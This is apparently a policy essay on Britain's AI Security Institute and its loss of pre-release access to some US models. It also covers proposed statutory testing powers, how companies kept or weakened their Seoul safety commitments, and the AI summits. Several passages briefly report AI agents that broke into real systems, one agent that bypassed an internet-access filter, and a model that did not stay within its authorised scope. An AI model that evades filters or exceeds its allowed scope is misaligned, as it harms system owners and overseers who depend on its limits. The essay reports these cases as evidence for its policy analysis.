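Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave access only to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had not submitted the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had access to it. ITPro described this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

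Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to certain US organisations. According to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, on the Greek news site Enikos, the company wrote in the same post that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a letter to Byrne that month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On this account, Anthropic had not singled Britain out. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him on the "trusted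 relationships" that let AISI test "a range of models", a careful phrase that does not promise access to every important model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

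A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's story. In a statement, AISI neither confirmed nor denied the request. It said it continued to work closely with the US government and leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Based on the reports, ITPro wrote that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models. ITPro asked both companies to confirm this, but neither had replied by publication.

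The American official's explanation is hard to reconcile with the test of Astra a few weeks earlier. US officials may have finished reviewing Astra before AISI received it, or they may not have applied the policy to every model. The request, as reported, was about the order of testing and did not rule out British tests. But if the American review finishes on launch day, AISI can test the model only once it is on sale, when its work may have no effect.

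The news came at a bad time for Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week promoting AISI as a leader in global AI safety. On 12 October, after weeks of talks with Washington and the developers, Narayan gave a more reassuring account in a speech at Imperial College London. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said AISI's scientists were now evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

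The only model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, is Google's, so naming it does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies in Politico's report, had resumed sharing new models. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, notes that he did not list all the models under evaluation. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

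| Claim | Who supports it | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office and AISI's director | Officially confirmed |
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 when it launched | AISI's director, and Anthropic's announcement that only US organisations had it | Confirmed |
| The White House asked both companies to withhold new models until a US review | Two unnamed sources in Politico, and a British official who spoke to Bloomberg | Well reported, but not publicly confirmed by the White House or the companies |
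| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | An inference from the timing and from Anthropic's remark about the US government | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Press reports based on Politico's story | Unconfirmed |
| AISI was testing the latest models by 12 October | Narayan | Confirmed for Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list the others |

AISI published its findings about unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 shortly before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. There is no public evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute, and the White House request better explains the exclusion, which also applied to every other foreign organisation. Still, any tester that needs a company's permission has to wonder whether it will lose access to the next model after a harsh report.

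### Proposals for statutory powers

Some members of both houses had pointed out AISI's weak position well before September. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a July 2026 debate in which a peer reminded ministers that AISI had no power to compel companies. A public petition goes further, asking for legal authority to evaluate every new model before release and block those that pose a threat (Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*).

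Kyle's 2024 plan to make the testing agreements binding had lost momentum by July 2025. When an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Her answer does not really address AISI's work, which takes place before anyone in Britain uses the model.

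In August 2026, peers proposed two quite different kinds of power as amendments to the cyber security bill. The text of the amendments appears in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

Lord Clement-Jones's clause would let AISI set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect the systems and their developers, and require a company to fix a failure. AISI could order a company to suspend or restrict a system that did not meet the standards. Ministers would define a frontier system in regulations, for example by training compute or capabilities, and would have to provide an appeals procedure.

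AISI could use these powers only where a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities, such as power or water. But AISI would often need to inspect a model to find out whether it posed such a risk. It could perhaps argue from tests of an earlier version or from what the developer had published. A company that wanted to keep AISI out could still dispute whether the condition had been met, and the model might be released before the dispute was settled.

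Baroness Kidron's clause would require AISI to assess and approve certain AI products and services before they became available in Britain. They would have to be shown to be unable to cross a list of "red lines", including evading human oversight, replicating without human control and substantially accelerating sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure.

It is very hard to show that a model cannot do something, because a failed test may mean only that the testers did not find the right method. A model that can complete a 32-step simulated attack might already have crossed the red line on infrastructure. If AISI read the clause literally, it might have to refuse the leading models, including those that British companies use to find weaknesses in their own defences.

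The clause might also cover very little, because it applies only to AI products that count as "relevant digital services" under the existing cyber regulations, and it is unclear whether chatbots do. Kidron tabled another amendment to find out, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A third amendment would give AISI a smaller role, by letting it decide that a small digital company was risky enough to come under the rules despite its size.

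Peers tabled these amendments for Grand Committee, where the Lords do not hold votes, so their main use was to make ministers explain their position. The Commons committee that wants a full AI law would leave enforcement to a new regulator instead of AISI. This has an advantage over Clement-Jones's version, because a developer's engineers will probably talk more freely about a model's faults to researchers who cannot order them to withdraw it. They would still have to trust AISI not to pass everything on to the regulator.

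### What could a right of access compel?

If Parliament had given AISI a right to test any frontier model before it went on sale in Britain, that right would have worked differently for each model in the September dispute.

A legal condition on sales in Britain would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone outside the United States. Parliament could have written a broader duty covering models not on sale in the country, but that would have meant ordering a company in San Francisco to hand over a model that the US government reportedly wanted to review first. Britain would have had few practical ways to enforce such an order.

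A right of access would give Britain more leverage over models for the general market, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A company that wanted British customers would have to let AISI test its model first. If the White House asked the company to keep the model from AISI, the company could satisfy both governments only by launching later in Britain, and some British customers would blame their own government for the delay. If Washington used its export controls, as it did in June, giving the model to AISI could be illegal under American law.

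A British legal right of access to models would be strongest over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It would add least for open-weight models that are already public, since AISI can download them without permission.

Parliament would also have to define "access". A company could comply with a vague duty by opening the public version of its model for two days with every restriction in place, but AISI would learn little from that. A useful law would have to require access to versions with fewer restrictions, for a minimum period and with enough computing power for the tests. Computing power could strongly affect the results, because AISI found that models complete longer cyber tasks when it lifts the token cap. If the law set no minimum, a company could comply and still make a dangerous model look fairly harmless by setting a low cap.

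Some of the help a safety institute needs from companies is harder to require by law. A testing team may need an engineer to explain why a model behaves oddly, or to say which flaws the company already knows about. A law can require the company to answer questions truthfully, but officials first have to know what to ask.

The government has proposed a more indirect power in the same bill. Under its "vendor-related directions", ministers could order the operator of an essential service to stop using, remove or modify a supplier's product that posed a risk to national security, even if the supplier was abroad (UK Parliament). The order would bind an operator under British jurisdiction, such as a power company, instead of the foreign developer.

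Ministers could use such a direction only if they considered it necessary and proportionate in view of a security risk, so a developer's refusal of a test would not be enough on its own. Still, a company might cooperate to avoid losing customers in energy, transport and health. The drawback is that a hospital could lose a useful tool because of a dispute between its supplier and the government.

### Would compulsion cost goodwill?

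One argument against statutory powers is that companies currently give AISI more than a law could demand. In return they get an expert test, which is little burden to them and makes their safety claims more credible. If testing became a legal duty, their lawyers might limit what AISI saw to the legal minimum. Companies might also launch later in Britain, or share less about early versions because anything they disclosed could lead to an order. De Zoete's emphasis on trusted relationships suggests that AISI values this cooperation highly.

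The argument has some force, especially for informal help that a statute can't easily describe. It is weaker as a case against any legal minimum, because a company that wants AISI's expertise could still offer more than the law required. Banks, for example, must answer their supervisors' questions by law, but they also talk to them informally because both sides expect to deal with each other for years. AI companies might do the same, although an American AI company can leave the British market much more easily than a British bank can.

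Voluntary cooperation also proved less reliable in September than ministers had suggested. In May, a minister told MPs that AISI was among the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models (Westminster Brief). Anthropic may have been willing to continue cooperating, but that would have made little difference if the US government wanted to keep the model in the country. A British statute would probably not have changed that.

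A modest law could still help by requiring developers to notify AISI before launching a frontier model in Britain and to provide a specified minimum of access, while leaving deeper cooperation voluntary. AISI could then publish a harsh report with less fear of losing access to the next model the company wanted to sell in Britain. Britain would still have to negotiate, as Narayan did in the weeks before his speech, for access to models that Washington keeps inside the United States.

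## Are voluntary commitments enough?

In August 2026, a few weeks after the first break-ins by AI agents became public, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the country's reliance on voluntary testing. According to ITPro's *Reports*, he said the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism", and that he would look at compulsory testing if it seemed likely to help. Opponents of binding rules have four main reasons to think compulsory testing would not help. Each reason may apply to some kinds of rule but not others, so they need separate answers.

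### The case against binding rules

A small country's law probably won't change a model that a company builds for the whole world, because the company can choose not to release it there. The best answer is for countries to combine their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members to make market access conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. These countries would have to agree on the tests, and then keep to the agreement when a company offered one of them early access.

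Even a very large market doesn't persuade every company. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. But companies can follow many useful rules without changing their models. Australia's planned duty to report incidents would have required OpenAI only to send one message promptly to the right office, and few companies would leave a country over that.

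The argument that companies tell a friendly government more than they would tell a regulator has some support in AISI's early access to models, although that access became less reliable in September 2026. Its weakness is that a government learns only from companies that want to talk. When the Future of Life Institute sent a questionnaire to nine developers, five answered. The four that didn't included xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the only companies to receive failing grades. (Their silence may have lowered the grades, since the reviewers had less to go on.)

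Such companies would probably give a regulator only grudging answers, as a supporter of voluntary testing could object, but a grudging answer to a specific question is better than no answer.

The argument that laws go out of date faster than guidance is strong for laws that set technical details, such as a compute threshold, but weaker for laws that leave those details to companies. California requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their own safety frameworks, according to the wording quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A developer can update its tests every month while its legal duty stays the same. However, companies that can update their promises can also weaken them, as several have done.

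The claim that binding rules drive away investment or provoke the United States has the least evidence behind it. Frontier AI laws are probably too new to show a clear effect on investment, and the figures on delayed releases in Britain and the EU don't measure investment. The US does put pressure on other countries over regulation, and its ambassador objected to Australia's online safety law. But going without a frontier AI law hasn't protected countries from US restrictions. Britain had no such law in June 2026 when it lost access to Mythos, and Singapore had none in November when the US began to require licences for chip exports to companies there. Both decisions may have had nothing to do with regulation. A country with strict rules might have fared worse, but that is a guess about how the US would react.

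These are good arguments against a middle power licensing frontier models on its own, but poor ones against legally requiring companies to report incidents or keep their published promises, unless companies already do so without a law.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The best test of the voluntary approach is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made to the British and South Korean governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

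The text, which is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them
- describe how it will keep risks below those thresholds
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below them
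- publish a safety framework covering these points by the next AI summit, which took place in France in February 2025
- explain any later change of approach in public, with reasons

The promise not to develop or deploy is weaker than a ban because the company chooses the threshold, tests its own model and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. For example, a company could promise to withhold any model that gives a novice "significant" help with making a pathogen, then decide that its new model gives only moderate help. The signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they didn't agree on who would do the assessing.

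### Who published a framework, and what was in it

Shortly after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of company frameworks, had eleven entries. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, including a draft from xAI. xAI gave itself until 10 May 2025 to finish the draft but missed that date too, as *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported. The company released a new version in August.

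By December 2025 Nvidia had also published a framework, bringing the total to twelve from 20 signatories. METR listed six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight companies as having failed to keep the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

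Some published frameworks left out parts of what the companies had promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies' frameworks had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This test is slightly harsh because the Seoul text allows thresholds that don't refer to capabilities. Even so, fewer than a third of the signatories had clearly written down the main parts of the promise.

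Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the quality of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because terms like "severe" had no measurable meaning.

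Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for an industry whose first safety framework appeared in 2023. The more informative figure is 54%, the score of a hypothetical company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. At least one company had already committed to each of those practices, so they can't all be impractical. The study covers companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their actual conduct.

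Seven experts set the wider grades in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, judging nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The complaint about the grade is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in 2024.

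### How the promises changed

Companies have revised their frameworks several times, which the Seoul text allows if they explain why. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies and recorded whether each commitment in the older version was kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

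He then checked whether the company's own announcement or changelog disclosed each change. Eight revisions came with such an account, and in these the companies left out 30% of the significant changes and mentioned another 34% only in general terms. Companies were more open about strengthening a commitment than about weakening one. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

One of his examples concerns Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from 2020–2024 rates. The next version dropped both the number and the dates, while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". An outsider could have tried to measure a doubling, but it is much harder to show that progress has accelerated "substantially".

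Zhu did much of the coding with Claude, a model made by one of the companies he was assessing, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models produced similar totals for a sample, but their codes often differed from his on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 34%.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, which Time magazine reported. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March but did not publish a safety document until about three weeks later. That document was short, and a fuller one followed at the end of April. The signatories also wanted Google to name the outside bodies that had tested the model and say when they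 had tested it.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by AISI. Google had labelled the March version experimental.

Both sides could find support in the Seoul text. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, but the text doesn't define deployment or say when the reports are due. Google could have completed every test in time and published the results later without breaking the promise as written. The parliamentarians had the better argument about the promise's purpose, since a hospital can't use safety information to decide whether to adopt a model if its staff are already using it when the information is published. A publication deadline would have settled most of the dispute.

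### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company also added regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety.

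Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument and may be true, but every developer can say the same about its competitors, and Anthropic could have said it when it made the pledge. The Seoul text contains no exception for competition. A promise to pause matters most when competitors carry on, because that is when a company is most tempted to break it.

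Anthropic explained its reasons in public, as it had promised at Seoul, but its account left out 27 of the 86 significant changes that Zhu counted in the new version. Of these 86 changes, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. The company had published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions but not for this one, the largest.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of a pause, but only if other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

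### Companies that paused anyway

A few weeks later, companies did stop some of their work, without a legal order and without waiting for each other. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and error) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

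In late September OpenAI paused much more of the training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI reported that an agent had bypassed a filter on internet access, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

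These pauses are the best evidence for the voluntary approach, because they must have cost a good deal of money. A published threshold may also have contributed to OpenAI's pause. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cyber security, and it paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet stricter controls.

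But these pauses were very different from the one that Anthropic had stopped promising. They were mostly short or partial, and they followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies or harmed outsiders. A company that has just found its agents in somebody else's servers has good commercial reasons to stop and fix the fault, but much less reason to stop for months because a model might be dangerous and the science of safeguards is behind. The pauses show that developers will stop to repair a known problem. That is valuable, but it is little evidence of whether a company would hold back a profitable model that has not yet harmed anyone.

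OpenAI also decided by itself when to resume. Outsiders had little way to check what had stopped or whether the new safeguards justified starting again.

### Which promises companies keep

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the US government, most of them in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Some companies may have had good security that they didn't want to describe, so a low score can reflect either secrecy or neglect.

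| Promise | How precise it was | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders check? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Fixed deadline, but loose on content | Low | Easily | 12 of 20 signatories by December 2025 |
| Explain changes to the framework | No required level of detail | Low, though sometimes embarrassing | Only by comparing versions | 30% of significant changes left out entirely, in Zhu's count |
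| Stop if risks cross the threshold | The company sets and judges the threshold | Potentially very high | Hardly | Four leading developers had weakened or dropped pledges by July 2026 |
| Protect model weights (White House) | General | Moderate to high | Hardly, since the details are secret | 17% average for public evidence |

Whether developers keep a commitment seems to depend most on how burdensome it is. They published documents far more readily than they bound themselves to stop work. But eight signatories didn't even publish documents, so making a commitment easy isn't enough to ensure that developers keep it.

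Public attention probably explains some of the difference. In the White House study, the six highest scores went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which journalists and governments watch closely. These companies also have large policy teams, so it is hard to separate the effect of attention from that of staff. xAI also gets plenty of attention, but it has one of the weaker records.

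A precise promise is easier for others to enforce through criticism, even if it doesn't make the company more willing to keep it. When xAI missed a deadline in May 2025, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, pointed it out within days. Nobody could point to so clear a breach of a threshold that depends on the word "substantially". Wang and colleagues recommend that governments specify what evidence would count as keeping a promise, fit each promise to the kind of company making it, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

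Outside checking is the least developed of these conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, notes that no standardised external audits check whether developers follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but it based this on Anthropic's own survey response.

A government could let companies write their own promises and then make those promises enforceable. California's law does roughly this, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. This approach also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to violate. Zhu found no sign that the law had made revisions to frameworks more transparent. By his stricter measure, which counts changes announced only in part as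 failures, companies failed to identify 60% of significant changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. These revisions are too few to judge the law by, but they suggest that a country copying it should specify what a framework must contain and require developers to list every significant change.

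## What have the AI summits achieved for their hosts?

Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023, and the Seoul commitments came out of the second. As host, a country with no leading AI company can still invite the countries that have one, choose the subject and write the first draft of the declaration. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted a summit, and Switzerland will host the next in June 2027.

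| Summit | Host's main subject | Who endorsed the main text | Severe AI risks in that text | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Possible catastrophic harm | The International AI Safety Report and Britain's AISI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | Weapons and escape from human oversight | Company commitments and a network of safety institutes |
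| Paris, February 2025 | Access, energy and jobs | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None, only a short paragraph on trust and safety | A platform for public-interest AI and an energy observatory |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and development | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | Voluntary charters and platforms |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Innovation and trust | Not yet held | Not yet written | Not yet held |

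### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain called the first summit to work out the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It persuaded both the United States and China to sign *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country, but they took on no specific duties.

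Britain achieved more through its work around the summit than through the declaration. It encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, and several did so days before the summit opened. It also launched AISI and commissioned a scientific report on AI risks.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. China Daily reported that leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. China signed none of the texts, but the signatories were much more precise than they had been at Bletchley. The ministers named two capabilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

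They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces this plan along with the other Seoul texts. But the statement that governments signed in Paris contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan, and in practice companies have set their own thresholds.

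### Why Britain and the United States did not sign in Paris

France wanted its summit to focus on who benefits from AI. The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) lists access for poorer countries first among its priorities, followed by open and trustworthy AI, competition, jobs and the environment. It has one short paragraph on trust and safety, in which the signatories praise the two earlier summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. The signatories also announced a platform for public-interest AI, which became the foundation Current AI, and an observatory on AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency opened two months later.

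The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign. According to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*, the government had reportedly objected to wording said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

Britain's official complaint was almost the reverse, as the Law Gazette pointed out. In a letter to a fellow peer, Twycross (2025), a government minister in the Lords, wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

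Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was difficult to pinpoint exactly what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street insisted that the decision not to sign was about Britain's national interest and not about the US. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners.

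Britain's official reason for not signing the Paris declaration is plausible based on that text alone, which barely touches on national security, but it is harder to accept after New Delhi. A year later, Britain endorsed a declaration there that contains even less about governance and nothing about national security, so it wasn't applying a firm standard. The United States also endorsed the declaration this time, which is consistent with Britain not wanting to sign without it but doesn't prove that. Britain had also changed its technology secretary in the meantime, and it may simply have wanted to please India.

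### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

Press reports give different numbers of endorsers for the New Delhi Declaration because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026 and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, China, Russia and Britain are on it.

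India got these governments to agree partly by leaving out whatever they might have argued about. The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". In the closest passage, on secure and trusted AI, the signatories affirm the importance of understanding "potential security aspects" and of voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration also omits "sustainable" and "inclusive", the two adjectives to which the US had reportedly objected in Paris.

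Most of the text is about access to computing power, skills, science and energy efficiency. It refers to a charter on spreading AI resources, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, and a shared library of security tools. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. For most of the initiatives, the governments only "take note", a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a project without promising support.

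Frontier companies made separate promises in New Delhi, the first about data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). A labour ministry could use such data to see which jobs are changing, but it would be of very little help to a government assessing whether a model can hack into a power station.

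The investment figures were much larger than any at the earlier summits. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) puts the pledges at more than $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology companies. These are pledges, not money spent. Companies also had commercial reasons to invest in such a large market, and may have held back announcements until the week of the summit, when they would get the most attention.

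### Lost focus or a fairer agenda?

In a little over two years, governments went from warning of catastrophe to issuing a declaration without the word "risk". One reading is that the summits lost their purpose. The Bletchley summit was meant to address dangers that no country could handle alone, whereas trade ministries and development banks already dealt with investment and access. On this view, governments stopped discussing severe risks together just before they needed to, since AI agents broke into real systems within months of the New Delhi summit.

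The other reading is that the first agenda suited the few countries that had frontier AI or expected to have it soon. Only three of the 28 countries at Bletchley were African, while twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that over half of people use AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so people there have reason to worry about being left out. In his foreword to the report, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued that for the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and the strength of institutions.

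Even before New Delhi, some academics had welcomed the move away from the earlier concentration on AI safety. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green approved of the move but were disappointed with what governments did about regulation.

There is a good case for a wider agenda, but widening it didn't require dropping risk. The Bletchley Declaration covered the digital divide and helping developing countries build their own capacity, as well as catastrophic harm. Poorer countries also have a stake in frontier safety, because an escaped AI agent can break into a hospital's computer systems in Kenya too, where there are probably fewer people to detect it.

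The need for agreement may better explain the omission. The Trump administration disliked talk of safety, and a text for 90 countries will usually contain only what the most reluctant important signatory can accept. India was probably not indifferent to the risks, since its own minister wrote about dangerous capabilities and failures with severe consequences in his foreword that same month.

### The International AI Safety Report

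The most durable international product of the Bletchley summit is a scientific report, the *International AI Safety Report*. Countries at the summit wanted a shared account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is, similar to the reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change provides for climate negotiators. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

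In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) credited the project with accomplishing a great deal quickly but noted its narrow scope, limited set of participants and short mandate. The project could easily have ended when that mandate ran out, but Britain kept it going. Because the field changes too fast for a yearly volume, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published an update on capabilities, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in October 2025. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

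More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, including a writing team of over 30. Outside specialists review the early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel of advisers nominated by governments. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one adviser, according to the summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website.

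The governments' advisers comment on the science but cannot veto a sentence, whereas governments on the climate panel approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Under the UK government's rules for the first report, the chair had the final decision, and the report had to stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. Because governments have no veto, the writers can be franker than diplomats would be, but a government can more easily ignore a finding it has not approved.

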